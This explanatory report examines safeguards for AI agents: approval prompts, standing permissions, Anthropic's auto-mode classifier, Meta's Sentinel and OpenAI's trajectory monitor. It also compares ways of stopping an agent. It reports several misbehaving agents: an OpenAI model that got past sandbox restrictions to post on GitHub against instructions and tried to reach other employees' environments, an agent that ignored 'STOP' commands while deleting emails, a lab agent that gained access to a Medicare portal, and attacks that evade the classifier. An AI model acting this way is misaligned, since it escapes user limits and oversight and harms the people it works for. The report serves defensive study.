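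Both companies keep the approval request out of the agent's control. Duet's request appears on a card showing the action, destination and content, and nothing the agent reads can approve or reject it. Liu and colleagues report that Muse's request goes straight to the user's app instead of through the conversation. A notice planted on the wholesaler's portal might lead the agent to request an order, and might even include a claim that the manager had agreed to it. Only the manager can approve the order, but the manager still has to notice that it is wrong.

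### One-time and standing permissions

In Muse, a one-time permission covers a single action, but a permission can also last for a task, a session, a set period or, if it is a standing permission, until the user revokes it. For the price check, the manager would probably want a standing permission for sending reports to her own phone and a one-time permission for each order.

The risk of a standing permission depends on its scope. If the agent may send messages only to the manager, a planted instruction can at worst make it send her a misleading report. If it may email anyone, a planted instruction can make it send her invoices to a stranger. Permission to write only to the wholesaler doesn't limit what the agent can send there, so Duet also scans outgoing messages and browser uploads for sensitive information. Anthropic acknowledges that this scan can miss things or block harmless messages.

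Anthropic says that in one mode of the Claude in Chrome extension, the user can also approve a plan once and Claude then carries out the steps on its own. Claude asks again before it departs from the plan, downloads a file or enters sensitive information on a page. A plan may be easier to judge than a single step, because the user learns more from "compare prices at two wholesalers" than from a request to open one page.

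Liu and colleagues argue that an agent should never remember approval for a payment or a password, no matter how often its owner chooses "always". Duet's rule on payments matches this. They also want each standing permission to have a scope that its owner can state in one sentence, and to appear in a list where the owner can revoke it. This list seems essential for an unattended agent, because a permission given in the spring may still apply in the autumn, when its owner has forgotten it.

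### How people answer permission prompts

The best data on how people respond to these requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The first three rows below are from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), and the other two are from its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026).

| Behaviour | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
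| Approving an action | Permission prompts for individual actions | 97% approved |
| Rejecting a plan | Plans that Claude presented for approval | 39% rejected |
| Turning prompts off | Interactive sessions | 25% started with prompts bypassed |
| Approving everything automatically | Interactive sessions of users who joined after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
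| Interrupting | Turns by the same group of users | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for more experienced users |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

An approval rate of 97 per cent doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. To test attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. People may take more care with their own files, but they would have to be several times more careful for the prompts to offer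 much protection.

Experienced users approve more actions automatically, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible for a programmer at a keyboard. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, although the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes. But the data covers only interactive sessions, so it can't show whether anyone supervises an agent that starts by itself at a scheduled time.

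Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its developer interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. Only 0.8 per cent of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, a category that includes ordinary actions such as emailing a customer. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see any checks that customers carried out in their own systems.

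How much users can check also depends on what the product shows them. According to Anthropic, Claude messages Dispatch users the outcome instead of every step, though they can open the session for details. Duet's users can't yet view its browser, NDTV Profit reports. Meta promises a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do. Seeing only the outcome is often enough to judge a spreadsheet, but the user may not learn that the agent emailed three suppliers to get the figures. Audit records can show this later if someone reads them.

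### Checking each action against the request

Anthropic has responded to careless approvals by letting software make more of the decisions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August, and Anthropic announced that it would become the default for most Claude apps from late October. The same classifier approves Duet's other actions, according to The Indian Express.

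Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without it. For other actions, a separate classifier model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the tool results, which could include text planted on a web page.

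The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning through the case. If it blocks the action again, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user. If the program has no way to ask, it ends.

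Suppose the price-check agent requests an order for 5,000 boxes. The classifier receives that request and the manager's instruction to compare prices. The manager never asked for an order, so the classifier should block it, whether the idea came from a planted notice or from the model.

The same design would miss the altered memory that doubled the price of boxes. When the agent enters €876 in the spreadsheet, its request matches the instruction to update the costs, and the classifier isn't given the portal's page, which lists the boxes at €438.

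Anthropic has published error rates for several tests of auto mode in Claude Code:

| Error | Sample | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% |
| Allowing an action that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 real cases | 17% |
| Allowing data theft | 1,000 artificial attempts | 5.7% |
| Allowing a dangerous command | The 1,053 commands from the study of paid testers | 11% |

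The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat the manager's message "sort out the box order" as permission to cancel the order. Anthropic has tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change so far has done more harm than good.

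The tester study is the strongest evidence for replacing prompts with an automatic check. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people had refused only six of those 116. A second review by equally inattentive people would therefore have caught about 5 per cent of what the classifier missed. Anthropic doesn't claim auto mode is better than a careful reviewer, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

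Outsiders have found weaknesses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier on Anthropic's behalf, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have an attack on auto mode that works 80 per cent of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). His claim makes it harder to rely on the earlier test in which none of 720 attacks succeeded.

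These figures cover only programming work. They don't measure how well the classifier judges an email to a supplier, which is closer to Duet's usual work.

### How Muse's Sentinel works

Sentinel is a separate agent that approves or refuses everything Muse sends to the internet. It runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is isolated from it.

According to Liu and colleagues' summary of Meta's documents, the system also tracks whether each tool process has read the user's data. A process starts "clean" and becomes "tainted" once it reads such data. A request can go out without the user's permission only if it comes from a clean process and fits a narrow policy. A process that has read the bakery's invoices would therefore need permission to send anything, whatever reason the agent gave. Under a separate rule, the user must approve the exact amount before Muse uses a stored card.

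This rule about data doesn't require Sentinel to work out what the manager meant, which is where Anthropic's classifier makes many of its mistakes. But most useful work involves the user's data, so a strict version would presumably produce many prompts. Users could stop the prompts by granting broad standing permissions, which would remove much of the protection. Meta's announcement gives no error rate for Sentinel, so the two systems' accuracy can't be compared.

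### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, each step could be routine when an agent opens an invoice, copies some figures into a document and shares the document with a supplier.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in an internal model that works on its own for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour getting past the restrictions of its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

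After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a restriction set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions.

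Pausing seems the right response for an agent that works unattended. If the monitor pauses the price check by mistake, the manager gets her report late. If the pause is justified, the agent stops until she looks, although it may have done some damage before the pattern became clear. A monitor that follows only one session could still miss a wrong note that takes three runs to cause harm.

OpenAI gives no numeric error rate. It replayed a small set of cases of the model misbehaving and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged every missed action low in severity, which seems generous. One was a command to shut down every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and it failed only because it timed out. In another case, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments. OpenAI restored limited internal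 access and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since.

### When nobody notices for months

Monitors can act during a run, but people may take much longer to discover what the monitors miss. In June 2026, an AI laboratory's agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The laboratory discovered this one to three months later, in August, and notified the government in September.

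This case involved a laboratory's agent, not a desktop product, so it is weak evidence of how often customers' agents get into systems they shouldn't. It is better evidence of how long a problem can go unnoticed. A bakery has no security staff, and its manager may not look at her agent's records unless a customer complains, so she has no reason to press a stop button until then.

For a small business, a short weekly check would probably be more useful than a complete log that nobody reads. The manager could look through the messages the agent sent, the orders in her accounts and the agent's standing permissions. She would then find an unwanted order within a week and could cancel it if the wholesaler hadn't shipped it.

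### What each way of stopping leaves behind

Once the manager knows there is a problem, she has several ways to stop the agent. Each one stops only part of the workstation.

| Step | What it stops | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| The computer goes to sleep | A local agent, until the computer wakes. A cloud agent loses only its link to that computer | Live logins, queued tasks and an unfinished run that may continue on waking |
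| Quitting the host application | A local agent's current run and its timer | Live logins on the disk, and scheduled tasks that resume when the application reopens |
| Signing out of a website | The agent's access to that site, if it uses the session that the user ended | The run itself, logins at other sites, connectors, and any saved password that lets the agent sign in again |
| Revoking a connector's token | New requests through that connector | The run itself, any browser login to the same service, and data the agent has already copied |
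| Ending a cloud session | The current run on the provider's servers | Cookies in the cloud browser, connectors and future scheduled runs |

None of these steps takes back a message the agent has sent. OpenAI quickly closed its model's unauthorised submission on GitHub, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose the manager finds an email she didn't write in her sent folder while the agent on her laptop is still working. If she closes the lid, the agent may resume when she opens it again to find out what happened. She should first quit the host application and any background service that would restart it. Then she can switch off the scheduled tasks, reopening the application if she needs to, and sign the agent out of her accounts. With a cloud agent, she should end the session first and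 then pause the schedule. If she only disconnects her mailbox, the agent can still order boxes through the portal.

A model provider can also stop agents on other people's computers by suspending access to the model they use. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that the company suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June and announced on 1 July that it was restoring access. An agent on a Mac mini that relied on either model would have stopped working. If its owner had named a substitute model, as OpenClaw allows, the agent could have continued. Suspending a model is also too broad a response to most incidents because it affects every customer who uses that model.

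### Why a stop message may not be enough

In February 2026, Summer Yue of Meta had to stop her OpenClaw agent at the machine after it ignored her messages. Accounts differ on what it deleted. Tom's Hardware and Vucense both describe an inbox, and Vucense reports that the agent deleted 200 emails and ignored repeated "STOP" commands. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) says that the agent deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Email seems more likely, since two of the three accounts agree on it. The figure of 200 is less certain because Vucense presents it only as reported.

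A "stop" message is input to the model, which may not receive it until the current step ends and may not stop even then. An agent that deletes one message a second can delete 200 in less than three and a half minutes, so even a short delay matters. Killing the process doesn't depend on how the model responds, because it ends the program that carries out the model's instructions.

A stop button can do the same without anyone running to the computer, as long as it makes the host application refuse every further tool request. The button also has to work from a phone if the user is usually somewhere else. Yue's case is therefore stronger evidence for having a stop that doesn't depend on the model than for owning the hardware.

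### Does depending on the host make an agent safer?

A local agent stops when its computer sleeps, and the best argument for counting this as a safeguard is that it works even if nobody has noticed a problem. Approvals fail if the manager clicks without reading, and monitors fail if they misjudge an action, but closing her laptop for the evening stops the agent in either case. This matters because people can take months to discover what an agent has done.

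The best argument against relying on sleep to stop an agent is that the computer sleeps regardless of what the agent is doing. A harmful task may run until the evening, and an agent can empty a mailbox in minutes. Sleep can also interrupt a harmless task halfway through. It doesn't alert the manager or give her any reason to check before the agent resumes.

The agent's dependence on the host is therefore a weak safeguard and can't replace a check on the agent's actions. The host application would protect the manager better if, after a long sleep, it showed her what was waiting and asked before continuing. Answering one question in the morning would be far less tiring than answering dozens of prompts during the day.

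A cloud provider could offer the same protection by letting users set the hours when an agent may act and enforcing those hours outside the model. If the manager allowed her agent to run only from 8:00 to 8:10 on weekdays, which is long enough for the price check, it could act for 50 minutes a week instead of the 45 hours that her laptop is open.
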